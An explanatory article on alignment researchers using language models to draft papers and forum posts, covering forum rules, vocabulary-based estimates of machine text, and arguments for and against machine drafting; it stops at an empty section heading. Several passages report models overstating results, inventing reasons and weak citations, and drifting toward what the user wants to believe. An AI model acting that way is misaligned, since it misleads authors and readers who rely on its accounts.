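# Using language models to draft alignment research papers and posts

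## What AI-assisted drafting is and how it spread in alignment research

AI-assisted drafting is any use of a large language model that leaves the model's wording in a text a person publishes, from a single changed phrase to a whole draft. A large language model (LLM, or "model") is a program, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, that is trained on text and writes and revises prose on request. Since 2023, AI alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, have used models to draft, edit and summarize their papers and forum posts. They disagree about how much of this is acceptable, and forums, conferences and preprint servers have written rules about it.

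A researcher with plots, rough notes and a voice memo about an experiment that partly worked could use a language model at every step of turning them into a post. The table orders these steps by how much machine text reaches the reader. Machine text here means wording that a model produced, whoever had the ideas.

| Step | What the model does | Machine text in the finished post |
|---|---|---|
| Criticise | Points out gaps, unclear passages and likely objections | None, if the researcher answers in her own words |
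| Outline | Sorts the notes into an order and proposes headings | At most the headings |
| Transcribe | Turns the voice memo into text and drops the "um"s | Very little, so long as it does only that |
| Edit lightly | Corrects or suggests changes to scattered sentences | Scattered words and phrases |
| Summarize | Writes the abstract or the opening summary | One paragraph, though often the most-read one |
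| Edit heavily | Rewrites several sentences in a row or adds paragraphs | Long stretches |
| Draft | Turns the notes into finished prose | Everything the researcher does not rewrite |

Criticism and outlining mostly fall outside the definition. People argue about the lower rows, and in practice the rows overlap. In March 2026 the forum LessWrong announced new rules on machine-generated text in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. In the comments, writers who dictate their posts said they have a model tidy the transcript. When another reader asked what the tidying involved, one answer was that it mostly removed stuttering. Another writer wanted help with clumsy wording, changes of mind and material that belonged in an earlier section. The first use is transcription and the second could easily be heavy editing, but both writers would probably describe what they do in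 the same words.

Requests for a "polish" vary just as much. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite sentences from scientific papers in five ways that researchers commonly ask for. One sentence reported that 46.6% of participants in a health study were primary school graduates, 9.4% drank alcohol and 13% smoked. Asked to fix the grammar, the model added a hyphen to "primary-school" and shortened a phrase about smoking. Asked to make the sentence more convincing to reviewers, it opened with "Notably" and called the participants a "cohort". Asked for a more cautious tone, it wrote "approximately 46.6%", "about 9.4%" and "roughly 13%", although the original gave the figures without hedging. A researcher in a hurry may not notice which of these kinds of changes the model made to her own sentences.

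### Where alignment researchers publish

Alignment research ranges from experiments on trained models to arguments about systems that nobody has built yet. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activity inside a neural network represents. Others test whether models deceive their users or evade oversight. Still others work with definitions, proofs and thought experiments, and their output looks more like philosophy or mathematics than laboratory science.

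Much of this work appears on forums. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and the linked Alignment Forum hosts more technical posts, which also appear on LessWrong. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. Its AI posts lean towards strategy, policy and funding. Papers go to arXiv, a server that has hosted research ahead of peer review since 1991, and many then go to peer-reviewed machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. One project often produces both a paper and a post. In a spring 2022 questionnaire completed by 22 alignment researchers, about half named the Alignment Forum as their main outlet.

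The forums matter here because readers have different grounds for trusting a post and an experimental paper. A paper rests largely on its data and code, so a reader can check a reported nine-point drop in accuracy even if a model phrased the sentence. In posts, authors frequently argue in the first person, saying that they found a result surprising, put 70% on a hypothesis, or gave up a line of work because something felt off. Readers can't check such statements against a dataset. They rely on a particular person who vouches for the statements, will answer questions about them, and loses some reputation if they turn out to be wrong. Participants in this debate call such statements testimony. A model filling out rough notes can easily write "I was surprised" about a result that didn't surprise anyone.

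The difference is only one of degree. Authors interpret their results in a paper's discussion section, and position papers, which argue for a view rather than report new findings, are almost entirely interpretation.

### From ChatGPT to late 2026

Some alignment researchers were experimenting with ChatGPT's predecessors before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A 2022 questionnaire asked alignment researchers how much time they had spent with GPT models and whether they would want a tool that expanded a rough outline into a full research post. One respondent worried that making writing easier would mostly produce more ideas that hadn't been fully thought through.

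Institutions responded quickly but differently. ICML banned machine-generated text from papers submitted to its 2023 conference, except as part of an experiment. During the same year, academic publishers moved towards allowing it if authors acknowledged it (Gray, 2025, *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*). Few authors acknowledged it. Surveys up to September 2023 suggested that perhaps 25% to 30% of researchers had used a model to help write a manuscript, but a search of two large databases found fewer than 500 papers from all of 2023 that acknowledged using generative AI.

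In the spring of 2024, several teams published lists of words that had suddenly become common in scientific writing, and the lists spread on social media. According to Gray, the use of some publicised words levelled off or declined from about then, while the use of less publicised ones, such as "crucial" and "additionally", kept rising. Authors (or the people configuring their tools) were evidently willing to hide signs of AI use, so any later estimate of AI use based on the publicised words would be too low.

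In 2025 LessWrong published its first rules on AI-assisted writing, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, which among other things asked authors to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of assisted text. That October, arXiv restricted review papers in computer science. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) describes this as a notable departure from the server's traditional openness.

In 2023 a researcher typically pasted a paragraph into a chat window and pasted the answer back. By 2026 an agent, meaning a model that carries out a series of actions by itself, could run the analysis, make the figures and write them up, which makes it harder to say where research assistance ends and drafting begins. The March 2026 update to LessWrong's editor let authors share a draft's editing link with an agent, which can then insert text, comments and suggested changes while the author watches. The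 update also required authors to put AI-generated text in marked blocks. In July the EA Forum began labelling posts automatically. In September arXiv received 40,363 submissions, more than in any earlier month, and from 1 October it limited each person to two new submissions a month.

### How much of the literature contains machine text

Few authors declare their use of models, so researchers estimate it from vocabulary. Models use certain words more often than people do, and if those words become much more common across a field just after November 2022, the increase gives some idea of how many texts were written or edited with a model.

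For example, Gray found that 13.8% of 2016 papers in Dimensions, a large database, contained the word "additionally". In relative terms, that share grew by no more than 9% a year through 2022, then by 20% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Gray also checked the names of colours, because there is no reason to expect models to overuse them, and found no comparable jump. From the number of papers above the earlier trend, he concluded that models had probably played a part in more than 10% of all papers published in 2024.

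This kind of count is a minimum, and it can be a very low one. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) explained why in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* and derived a tighter minimum. For example, they used the frequency of the word "these" in biomedical abstracts from 2018 to 2022 to project that 33% of abstracts would contain it in December 2025 if language models did not exist. The observed figure was 50%. The naive conclusion from the difference is that models were used on at least 17% of abstracts.

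But some of the abstracts that a model touched would have contained "these" anyway, and the subtraction misses them. Write *q* for the observed share of texts with the word, *h* for the share one would expect from people alone, *m* for the share among texts a model has touched, and *β* for the unknown fraction of texts it has touched. Then

*q* = (1 − *β*)*h* + *βm*, and so *β* = (*q* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*).

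Nobody can observe *m* directly, but it cannot be larger than 1. Setting *m* to 1 gives the smallest *β* that fits the data, which is 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%.

That lower bound is still low, because many machine-edited abstracts do not contain "these". Holzwarth and colleagues therefore looked for texts containing at least one word from a group chosen from a list of 379 marker words. A bigger group brings *m* closer to 1, where the formula becomes nearly exact. It also raises *h*, and once almost every human text contains one of the words, the estimate becomes too noisy to use. They tried groups of many sizes, discarded those that gave noisy estimates, and kept the highest remaining lower bound as their estimate.

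They applied this to 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025. The share of papers with excess model vocabulary was 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, reaching 89% in December 2025. A paper counts if any part of its main text shows signs of model use, so the 89% includes papers in which a model polished one paragraph as well as papers written entirely by a model. When the team compared random 255-word samples to control for section length, the December estimate was 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods. Authors therefore used models most in the part of a paper closest to a forum post, where they interpret their findings.

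The method behind the 89% estimate was accurate to within two percentage points in simulated collections of 100,000 texts, where the team had set the true share in advance. However, the simulation assumed that human vocabulary did not change, which may not be true. People who read model prose all day may pick up its words without using a model to write, which would raise the estimate, while others avoid those words on purpose, which lowers it. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge both effects and expect them to be smaller than the effect of direct editing. They also cite a publisher's survey from mid-2025 in which over 70% of respondents said they used models for writing assistance, and people are more likely to under-report such use than to exaggerate it. The 89% could be off by a fair amount without changing the conclusion that most biomedical papers now contain some machine-edited text.

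A second family of methods tries to measure *m* instead of bounding it. Researchers collect human text from before ChatGPT, have a model produce the same kind of text, and count how often each word occurs in both. Then they find the blend of the two that would give the word frequencies in new papers. In an invented example, a word occurs in 2% of human sentences and 10% of a model's. If it occurs in 4% of the sentences in this month's abstracts, the blend is three quarters human and one quarter machine, since 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%. Using a whole vocabulary instead of one word makes the estimate much steadier.

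*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many sentences language models had substantially modified, beyond basic spelling and grammar corrections, in 1.1 million papers and preprints from January 2020 to September 2024. By September 2024, the estimates for computer science papers on arXiv were 22.5% of sentences in abstracts and 19.6% in introductions. The estimate for mathematics abstracts was 7.7%. On test sets with known proportions of machine text, the method's errors were below 3.5 percentage points. It gave 2.4% for computer science in November 2022, when ChatGPT had been public for one day, which is a fair indication of how much it reports when almost no text is machine-modified. Its weakness is that the results depend on the machine text used for comparison. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two teams using this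 general approach on computer science abstracts from early 2024 got 18% and 35% because they had prompted different models in different ways.

The 22% estimate was for a while the standard figure for computer science, but it describes the models and habits of more than two years ago. It also cannot be compared with the 89% to show a trend, because Liang and colleagues estimated a share of sentences, while Holzwarth and colleagues estimated a share of papers. If a model rewrote one sentence in five in every paper, the first measure would be 20% and the second would be 100%.

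Neither method can show whether a model helped write an individual paper. A third of biomedical abstracts would contain "these" even if no models were used, so finding the word in one abstract is almost no evidence that a model helped write it. The inference works only because chance differences between authors cancel out over thousands of texts, but the resulting estimate of overall use may be quite accurate.

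### What is known about alignment researchers in particular

No survey appears to have asked alignment researchers how they use models in their writing. In 2024 the technology company AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers and, separately, the wider effective altruism community, with about 375 respondents in all, but it asked about demographics, personality and views about the field. The 2022 questionnaire covered writing, but it reached only 22 people and came before ChatGPT.

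Surveys of researchers in general give some idea of which uses in the table are most common. *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024), by Zhehui Liao and colleagues, surveyed 816 researchers from all fields, and 81% said they used models in their work. Half had used one to fix grammar or rephrase sentences, and 21% had used one to draft paragraphs from their ideas. In a spring 2024 survey by the journal *Nature*, which Holzwarth and colleagues include in their overview, 28% of 5,229 researchers had used a model to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. Editing was much more common than drafting in both surveys, but models have improved so much since then that this may have changed.

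The corpus estimates apply only loosely to alignment research. Much of that research is machine learning, and Liang and colleagues found a higher share of machine text in computer science than in any other field they measured. In *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025) counted 300 words typical of language models across 17 million papers and also found an especially strong signal in computer science and engineering. They took their word list from science and engineering abstracts, however, which somewhat biases the comparison toward those fields. These findings suggest that alignment papers are at least as affected as biomedical ones.

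Geography, by contrast, suggests lower use in alignment research. Many alignment researchers work in the United States and Britain, and Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 39% of biomedical papers with American first authors showed signs of model use in 2025, compared with 28% for British first authors and 82% for Chinese ones. The British figure has a standard error of seven points, and the team warns that some of the national estimates are too low. Still, a field made up largely of fluent English speakers has less need of a model to correct its English. These numbers are consistent with model use in anything from a minority of alignment papers to nearly all of them.

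There is even less evidence for forum posts, and it is anecdotal, because all of these studies drew on journals, preprint servers and databases of scholarly papers. An EA Forum post titled *ai should not be used for research writing tasks*, whose author had attended a grant-writing day for AI safety academics, complains of an implicit assumption among effective altruists that AI should be used for all writing tasks. A comment by Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, under LessWrong's March 2026 announcement is perhaps more telling. He listed four of his own posts, including a widely read guide to entering his field, and said that a model had helped substantially in writing them. LessWrong's moderators ran the four posts through their detection software, and all scored zero.

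## The case for writing every sentence yourself

Some people on the forums where alignment researchers publish think authors should write every sentence that appears under their names. Few of them object to using models for other tasks. In *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, Justis Mills (2026) recommends asking Claude for sources, fact checks and criticism, then writing the text yourself. Mills edits drafts for LessWrong authors, so readers might expect him to care about prose. Most researchers care more about the ideas, and they need a reason to think it matters who chose the words.

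### What an assertion commits the author to

LessWrong user TsviBT (2025) gives the fullest answer in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. Two people could think along different lines and happen to publish identical texts. TsviBT thinks the difference matters even to a reader who sees only the text, because the reader has to decide how far to believe it, what to ask about it and how to deal with the person who published it. Those decisions all depend on how the text came about.

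Listeners can rarely check a public claim, so they rely on the speaker, who takes on commitments by making it. According to TsviBT, someone who asserts a claim implies that her words mean roughly what the listener thinks they mean, that the claim is relevant, that it represents her real view, and that she reached it in a way that usually leads to true beliefs. She also implies that she will keep thinking about it and will answer questions. And she stakes some of her reputation. Readers remember who turned out to be right, and they judge each subject separately, so they may trust someone's mathematics and ignore her forecasts. They make allowances for "this is just a guess", but they shouldn't make any for an author who turns out to be wrong and then explains that a model wrote that part.

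Machine text comes with none of these commitments. If a model wrote that an effect "probably" comes from the longer prompts, the author may have no view on it when a reader asks her why. TsviBT concludes that nobody should share machine text as though a person had written it.

Machine text also makes it easy to mistake one source for several. In TsviBT's example, David is inclined to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, David has only one witness, though he thinks he has two. Similarly, if three researchers ask the same model why a training method works and each posts the answer under her own name, readers will see three people agreeing about something that perhaps none of them has looked into.

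One commenter on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* objected that judging a text by the process behind it amounts to endorsing ad hominem attacks. That would be a fair complaint about an argument whose every step the reader can check, but TsviBT is mainly concerned with claims that the reader can't check. Another commenter considers recent models more reliable than most people. That may well be true, but it doesn't solve the problem of reputation. Readers can learn to discount what a habitually overconfident researcher says only if the confidence in her posts is her own.

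### "Just give me the prompt"

TsviBT presents anyone who is about to post machine text with a dilemma. Suppose the text contains something surprising. If you haven't investigated it thoroughly, you don't know that it's true and shouldn't post it. If you have, you now know enough to write something better and more interesting yourself, even as a stream of consciousness. (And if nothing in the text is surprising, why post it?)

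The advice about unchecked claims is hard to dispute, though it isn't specific to models. As one commenter said, it amounts to not citing dubious sources without checking them. The advice to people who have checked is weaker. Another commenter called it simply false, because making a text readable is a separate skill that not everyone has. This seems right. A researcher can spend a month confirming a result and still write it up badly, particularly in a second language. TsviBT would rather have the bad version, because a reader can often work out what a person was struggling to say, and a model's tidy version may have lost it. Similarly, a PhD student in the comments had a supervisor who kept running sketches of mathematical ideas through a model and sending them back. They looked more like a publication, but the student didn't find them helpful. Some readers will still prefer the tidy version,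 and either way it doesn't follow that everyone who has checked a result can write it up better than a model.

The dilemma also assumes that the model supplied the surprising content. A researcher who gives the model her own plots and notes already knows the result, even if it is new to her readers. The relevant challenge for her is another one from TsviBT, who asks why not just publish the prompt.

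Several commenters thought this meant a prompt that readers would run themselves. They pointed out that models answer differently each time and that readers may not have access to the same one. TsviBT replied that the request was for the short, raw version of the idea. Someone about to ask a model for three paragraphs on why countries have to enforce borders could just post "countries have to enforce borders", because the three paragraphs would add nothing of her own. TsviBT would not object if she asked the model for concrete cases, checked them, and explained what they showed.

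This is convincing for short prompts, but less so for six pages of notes in private shorthand, or for long conversations in which, as another commenter described, the author steers and revises a text over many rounds. Nobody else wants to read those. Authors can still test a draft by comparing it with their notes. If the draft is three times as long, they should be able to say where the other two thirds came from.

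### Clear prose as evidence of thought

Mills argues that when a model writes the prose, readers can no longer infer from its clarity that someone has worked out the idea. A person who writes about something she doesn't understand produces a mess until she has sorted out the idea, so when Mills reads clear prose, he assumes that somebody has done the sorting. But a model will write clearly about an idea that is vague or stupid. It also produces the other signs of care. If an author asks for citations and no good ones exist, it will link to bad ones in an authoritative tone. If she asks it to find holes in a muddled argument, it will make up some issues, and she will then hedge against them. She ends up with a post that has sources and plenty of caveats, even though nobody has worked out the idea.

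Some invented numbers illustrate how much a reader could lose. Say 20 posts in every 100 contain a worked-out idea. Of those, 80% read clearly, while only 10% of the other posts do. That makes 16 clear posts with a worked-out idea and 8 without, so a clear post is worth reading two times in three. Now suppose everybody uses a model and 90% of both kinds read clearly. That makes 18 clear posts with a worked-out idea and 72 without, so a clear post is worth reading one time in five, which is no better than picking posts at random.

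Who is harmed depends on whether readers can recognise machine text. If they can, they will discount it, and authors who used a model to write up good ideas will lose readers. Mills's post is largely a warning to these authors. If they can't, they will have less trust in everyone who writes clearly, including those who never used a model.

An obvious objection is that clear prose was never a good signal of clear thinking. In *In Defense of Writing With an LLM*, a reply to Mills written with Claude, Łukasz Stafiniak (2026) observes that academic philosophy is full of elegant prose around muddled thinking, and of original ideas in nearly unreadable papers. The unreadable papers do little to weaken Mills's argument. When a commenter told him that their writing got messier the more they thought about a subject, he replied that he thinks it's basically true that unclear ideas come out as a mess,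 but that he doesn't claim clear ideas always come out clearly, because writing is hard. In the invented example, even if the share of good posts that read clearly fell from 80% to 40%, half of the clear posts would still be worth reading.

Elegant but muddled writing is more of a problem for his argument. If it was already common before 2022, readers have lost less than he thinks. Neither he nor Stafiniak gives figures.

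Although Stafiniak defends writing with a model, he also thinks Mills has understated the danger. In his view, current models not only polish a vague idea but build a coherent case for it, with arguments, citations and implications, and the case drifts towards what the user wants to be true. An author could start with a clear thought and finish with a more flattering and less accurate one.

Mills's best illustration comes from his own work. He was revising an academic paper's abstract to address reviewers' comments. He had several papers to get through, and the project's owner had encouraged him to use AI to meet the deadlines. He gave Claude the paper and the comments and asked for a new abstract. The result looked good, and he was tempted to use it. Instead he wrote his own from scratch, using Claude's to remind himself which paper this was and what the reviewers wanted. As he wrote, he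 noticed that Claude had included material the abstract didn't really need and emphasised points that weren't that important, which he had missed when skimming. He then showed Claude his version. Claude raised two nitpicks, and he agreed with one and fixed it in his own words.

This is one abstract, and the person comparing the two versions had written one of them. But it is a believable account of how an experienced editor can approve a text after reading it and find the faults only when he tries to write it himself. The story also shows that Mills and TsviBT are worried about different things. Mills was the editor, so by TsviBT's standard the abstract he wrote was no more the authors' own testimony than Claude's would have been. If his was better, it was because someone had thought about what the paper needed.

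### Vouching that a sentence is worth reading

A LessWrong moderator who partly disagreed with the announcement gave another reason in the comments on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. The moderator argued that anyone who publishes a sentence implicitly vouches that it is interesting and adds something to a wider conversation, whether or not it expresses their opinion. This concerned the moderator more than false "I" statements did.

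Writing takes effort, so an author who types out a paragraph on earlier research presumably thinks readers need it. That gives readers some reason to believe they do. When a model adds the same paragraph, the author only has to leave it in. One commenter made a similar point, calling writing something yourself a "proof-of-work" that using a model greatly reduces.

This argument applies to sentences that the testimony argument mostly does not rule out. For example, the sentence "Interpretability is an important area of research" contains no "I", and the author believes it and could defend it under questioning. It misleads nobody, but it still wastes a few seconds of every reader's time. TsviBT reasons similarly about capital letters, which TsviBT used to leave out in public to save effort but now mostly includes, because a slight inconvenience adds up over 100 or 1,000 readers.

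However, an author can vouch for a sentence without having written it. She can cut whatever isn't worth reading from a machine draft and honestly vouch for the rest. Gwern proposes roughly this in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, which says a human must improve machine text before posting it, unless it is posted as a sample of machine text. The dissenting moderator made a similar exception for Neel Nanda, whose posts involve a lot of editing by a model but begin and end with a lot of human work. The moderator thought that more than three quarters of LessWrong users would be making a mistake if they made a model a significant part of their writing process. So the vouching argument requires authors to cut machine drafts heavily, and it supports writing everything by hand only for those who won't.

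### Do the arguments need models to lack minds?

One premise in TsviBT's summary of the testimony argument is that, as of 2025, machine text doesn't have the relevant mental elements behind it. Many commenters disputed this. One pointed out that GPT-5, given a hard scientific task, wrote code, corrected itself and could look up new information, which looks a lot like investigating. TsviBT allowed that models may well have the internal states that grammar and simple facts require, but denied that they have the deeper ones that generate new concepts. That claim is about the models of 2025, so it would be unwise to base a lasting norm on it.

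This view doesn't depend on the premise that models lack minds. One reader commented that even if models are minds, their text is "not *your* testimony". Another compared machine drafting to hiring a ghostwriter to expand a rough draft. The same objection would apply to ghostwriters, who do have minds, but ghostwriting never became a problem because ghostwriters cost much more than a model does.

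LessWrong's moderators based their rule partly on TsviBT's argument and took the same position when they announced it in March 2026. They object simply because someone else produced the text, and they compare this to plagiarism. People usually condemn plagiarism for stealing credit, but it also misinforms readers about what the plagiarist believes. If readers ask why she is so confident of a claim, she may have to admit that she didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, isn't that confident.

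The arguments from clear prose and from vouching don't depend on the premise that models have no views worth knowing, since both are about how much human thought went into a text. If models do have such views, readers should be told which model holds them. One commenter wanted models to have their own LessWrong accounts and to gain or lose standing there like anyone else.

### The author who stands behind every line

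The case for writing every sentence yourself is harder to make when the author is careful. In the discussion of the March 2026 rules, Nanda suggested that such an author should stand by the piece as much as if he had written it himself, and cut anything from the model that would be false testimony. It is still an open question whether a piece that meets this standard lacks anything.

In a comment on *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, TsviBT made an early version of the testimony argument, saying that going through a model's text and nodding along is "not the same" as writing it. TsviBT wanted people to stake their word on what they publish, and also wanted to see how they think. An author who has checked every line does stake her word on it. She can answer questions and take the blame, as a minister does for a speech that an official drafted. But readers also learn how she thinks from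 her choice of words, her emphasis and the parts she leaves rough, and they lose this when a model writes the text, even if she checks it. She might approve "several factors contribute to this effect" because it is true, when she would have written "I think it's mostly the learning rate" herself. Readers would have learned more from her own sentence, including what to ask her next.

TsviBT concedes that the objection weakens as the author changes more of the text, and said in the comments that it also weakens if she checks so carefully that she would have changed any of a hundred details had they been wrong. The evidence on how often people check like that is anecdotal and mostly discouraging. A LessWrong moderator told Nanda that authors, including many with high karma (the site's score for well-received contributions), are surprisingly bad at judging whether they stand behind a text. In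 the same discussion, a writer who was two thirds of the way through a long series of posts, based on dictation that Claude had cleaned up, reported no sign of the model adding or dropping points. The writer had been satisfied with the posts until rereading them, but then found them basically useless and replaced nearly every sentence by hand. The writer mostly blamed the dictation, which hadn't been detailed enough for other readers.

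Stafiniak's essay contains a clearer example. Its postscript opens by reporting that a friend had challenged the authors after reading a draft. Stafiniak then adds a correction in brackets, saying that Claude had jumped to conclusions and the friend had not seen the article. No reader could have caught this error, but Stafiniak did, which speaks for careful checking. He also says openly that he lets some of Claude's supporting arguments stand because they are interesting, not because they are exactly what he would have written, which falls well short of standing behind every line.

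Readers usually can't tell which kind of author they are dealing with. LessWrong's moderators once featured a post that Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, had written with Claude Opus 4.1 and then edited substantially. A commenter worried about its first-person statements, such as one about spending a lot of time unsupervised online as a teenager and finding it basically great. Shlegeris then posted the draft he had written before involving the model, and it contained the two statements the commenter had picked out, word for word. The testimony was his own, but readers could confirm this only because he had kept the draft and was willing to show it. Other authors could do the same with almost no effort.

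### Essays and methods sections

The commenter who raised the Shlegeris case also imagined two posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that anyone can verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a simple claim about whole numbers. The other collects first-person accounts of human rights abuses from Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. The first post would be just as valuable if a model had produced the number, but the second would be worthless if a model had produced the accounts. Another commenter argued more generally that most text is about the world and that what matters is whether it is accurate. This commenter would happily read a model's explanation of a proof that software had checked, as long as the model's part was clear. TsviBT largely agreed, but thought this left out important cases, such as when people weigh evidence that others can't easily verify and stake their reputation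 on the result.

This suggests that a model could safely write a methods section but not an essay. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, divides his writing along similar lines. He himself writes anything that expresses an opinion or uses "I", but will let a model write documentation for his software (Willison, 2026). He still removes sentences such as "This is designed to help make code easier to maintain" from the documentation, because the model has made up the reason.

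Methods sections often give reasons for the researchers' decisions, such as "We used layer 12 because it separated the two classes best" or "we excluded two runs that failed to converge." A draft generated from the code and logs may correctly include the use of layer 12 but give a sensible reason for it that isn't the real one, when the researcher simply tried layer 12 first and it worked. Publishing the code wouldn't expose this error, because code rarely records the reasons for decisions. A methods section therefore contains a good deal of testimony from the researchers, and much of it is hard to check.

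But readers only need that testimony to be accurate. Hardly anyone reads a methods section to find out how the author thinks. If she has checked every step and every stated reason, it makes little difference who phrased them. An essay on whether future models are likely to deceive their developers, by contrast, is useful mostly for the author's own weighing of the considerations. The case for writing every sentence yourself is strong for such an essay, and nearly as strong for the discussion section of a paper. In a methods section, it mainly matters that the author checks every sentence, which can take a while. A commenter on Mills's post agreed that the wording matters little in a paper that just reports an experiment and its result, but had found that Claude overstated results so persistently that it would often have been easier to write the paper without it.

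## The case for letting a model draft under the author's direction

Researchers who defend machine drafting mostly accept that an author is responsible for every sentence under her name, but they don't think she has to have typed it herself. The best-known of them is Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has described his method in enough detail for others to copy it.

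### From voice memo to post

Nanda dictates a complete rough draft, then gives the recording to Gemini with samples of his past writing and an instruction to preserve his voice as much as possible. He edits the result until he is happy with it. In the comments on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, he said that Gemini's version is usually close enough to his voice to need only light editing, although some posts took heavy editing. Most, but not all, of the final wording is his.

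He gives the model a lot to imitate. In the acknowledgements of *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Nanda thanked "my co-author Gemini 2.5 Pro" and mentioned a prompt with a long voice memo and 200,000 tokens of old blog posts. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads. That many come to roughly 150,000 words, which is longer than most books.)

The four posts Nanda listed for LessWrong's moderators are substantial. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* explain why his team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models and turned to work it can test on today's models, a change he also presented in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* is a guide for newcomers, and the fourth post defends research into using models' internals.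 All four scored zero on LessWrong's detector, perhaps because little machine wording survived Nanda's editing, or because the detector can't recognise text produced this way. The moderator who reported the scores hadn't looked at the posts very closely.

Samples of past writing don't always work this well. In *Better Writing Through Claude*, a blogger describes working with Claude, which had a book and hundreds of the blogger's posts to imitate. For one essay, Claude proposed a couple of dozen angles and over a hundred points, and the two of them narrowed these down in about half an hour. Claude then read some of the blogger's earlier work and drafted about 3,000 words. The draft still needed structural repairs, web searches, several rounds of alternatives for each paragraph that sounded wrong, and a fact check. It kept slipping back into Claude's own style, and the blogger still finds editing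 the slowest and most painful part. Samples probably work better for Nanda because Gemini starts from sentences he has already spoken, while Claude started from an outline.

Buck Shlegeris, whose post with Claude Opus 4.1 fooled some readers, did something in between. He gave Claude a detailed outline, an old draft with a different structure and an essay to show his style. He went back and forth with Claude over the text, then edited it himself.

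People who dictate tend to skip what they already know, and a model that only tidies the transcript will leave those gaps in. The LessWrong writer who threw out most of a long series of dictated posts later explained that they had seemed good at first because they would have been a reasonable explanation for the writer three months earlier, but hardly anyone else could have followed them.

### Suggestions, interviews and mixed writing

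Some people who use models heavily never let one write a sentence. One commenter on LessWrong's new rules asks a model what to change in a draft, decides which suggestions make sense, and types in every change by hand. The commenter finds the thought of publishing a model's words repellent, but would think it odd not to consult one on anything important. A moderator replied that people who don't do this for serious writing are arguably making a mistake, and that LessWrong lets models comment on drafts for this purpose. Opponents of machine drafting have little objection to this either. *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything* (2026), an EA Forum post, even accepts passages that a model has rewritten for clarity, as long as a person deliberately accepts or rejects each edit.

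*Writing With Robots* (2026) describes another way to use a model without having it write the text. Claude interviewed the writer at length about why they write, who they write for, and which authors they want to sound like. It also read their past work and produced a style guide, which it now helps them follow. The writer does all the writing because they think AI doesn't yet write as well as they do.

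At the other extreme is what LessWrong users call "cyborg" writing, in which human and machine sentences are so mixed that nobody could tell them apart. Readers associate it with the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit. Stafiniak describes a similar process more fully in his defence of writing with Claude. Claude first produces a broad survey of a topic. Stafiniak points out, in a phrase or a paragraph, what is missing, Claude works that in, and they repeat this for several hours. He compares it to writing poetry, where he would try out words to discover a thought he hadn't yet expressed. He admits that he produces most of his articles in a more ordinary way, by reading some philosophy, telling Claude what to write about and editing the result.

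Readers disagree about how good such writing is. One wrote that Kulveit's posts had almost always been valuable and that the newer ones are just as useful and more frequent, even if some sentences sound like a model's. Another had found that posts described as moderately assisted were always a waste of time. Both knew or suspected how the posts had been written, so their opinions are weak evidence of the writing's quality.

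Nanda advises other researchers to be more cautious than he is when blogging. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), he suggests giving a model your research notes and asking for the key points, then checking its answer for anything missing, superfluous or misleading. Authors with writer's block can ask for a first draft, but he tells them, "Do not just copy this into your paper". He finds that the model sometimes has good ideas and that irritation at a poor draft can get an author writing. MacLullich's *Comprehensive ML Paper Writing Guide* (2026) shares a version of a file that gives Claude the combined advice of Nanda and three other researchers for use in writing and polishing papers.

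### Posts that would otherwise go unwritten

Mills thinks that once your thinking is clear, you can write the text yourself. Stafiniak answers that many people won't write at all if they have to write the text themselves, so the choice is "between AI-written and unwritten". He has a full-time job and years of philosophical ideas in notebooks and chat logs, and without Claude he would have left them there. With Claude he was producing about one article a day, which he says is probably unsustainable. He adds that Mills is a professional editor, for whom writing by hand takes less effort.

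This argument has some force in alignment research, where people often have results they never get round to explaining. Nanda regrets that papers leave out much of what researchers learn from a project, including which steps were hard, what they misunderstood for months, their hunches about the big picture, and tips for anyone repeating the work. He likes to put this material in an appendix or an accompanying blog post. Busy teams drop it, though a researcher could dictate it in twenty minutes. It also consists almost entirely of the researcher's own experience and judgment, so a model that fills the gaps with plausible hunches would ruin it. Nanda's method suits this material much better than drafting from an outline does.

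But some researchers would have written the paper anyway, so for them the comparison with an unwritten paper is wrong. Some texts are also better left unwritten. In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel reports that prospective students send him drafts for which he would bet a model came up with the idea, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. He expects mediocre submissions to overwhelm conferences. The author of such a paper saves a week, but each reviewer and reader loses an hour working out that it isn't worth reading.

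The EA Forum writer responds similarly to people who want to speed up urgent policy memos, arguing that Washington already has more reports than anyone reads but lacks accurate and thoughtful ones. The writer is less convincing on speed itself. Early in the post, they list it as a real advantage of writing with AI, but near the end they say AI wouldn't make them much faster. The two statements are consistent only if AI saves time by lowering quality, as the writer suspects.

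### What the experiments timed

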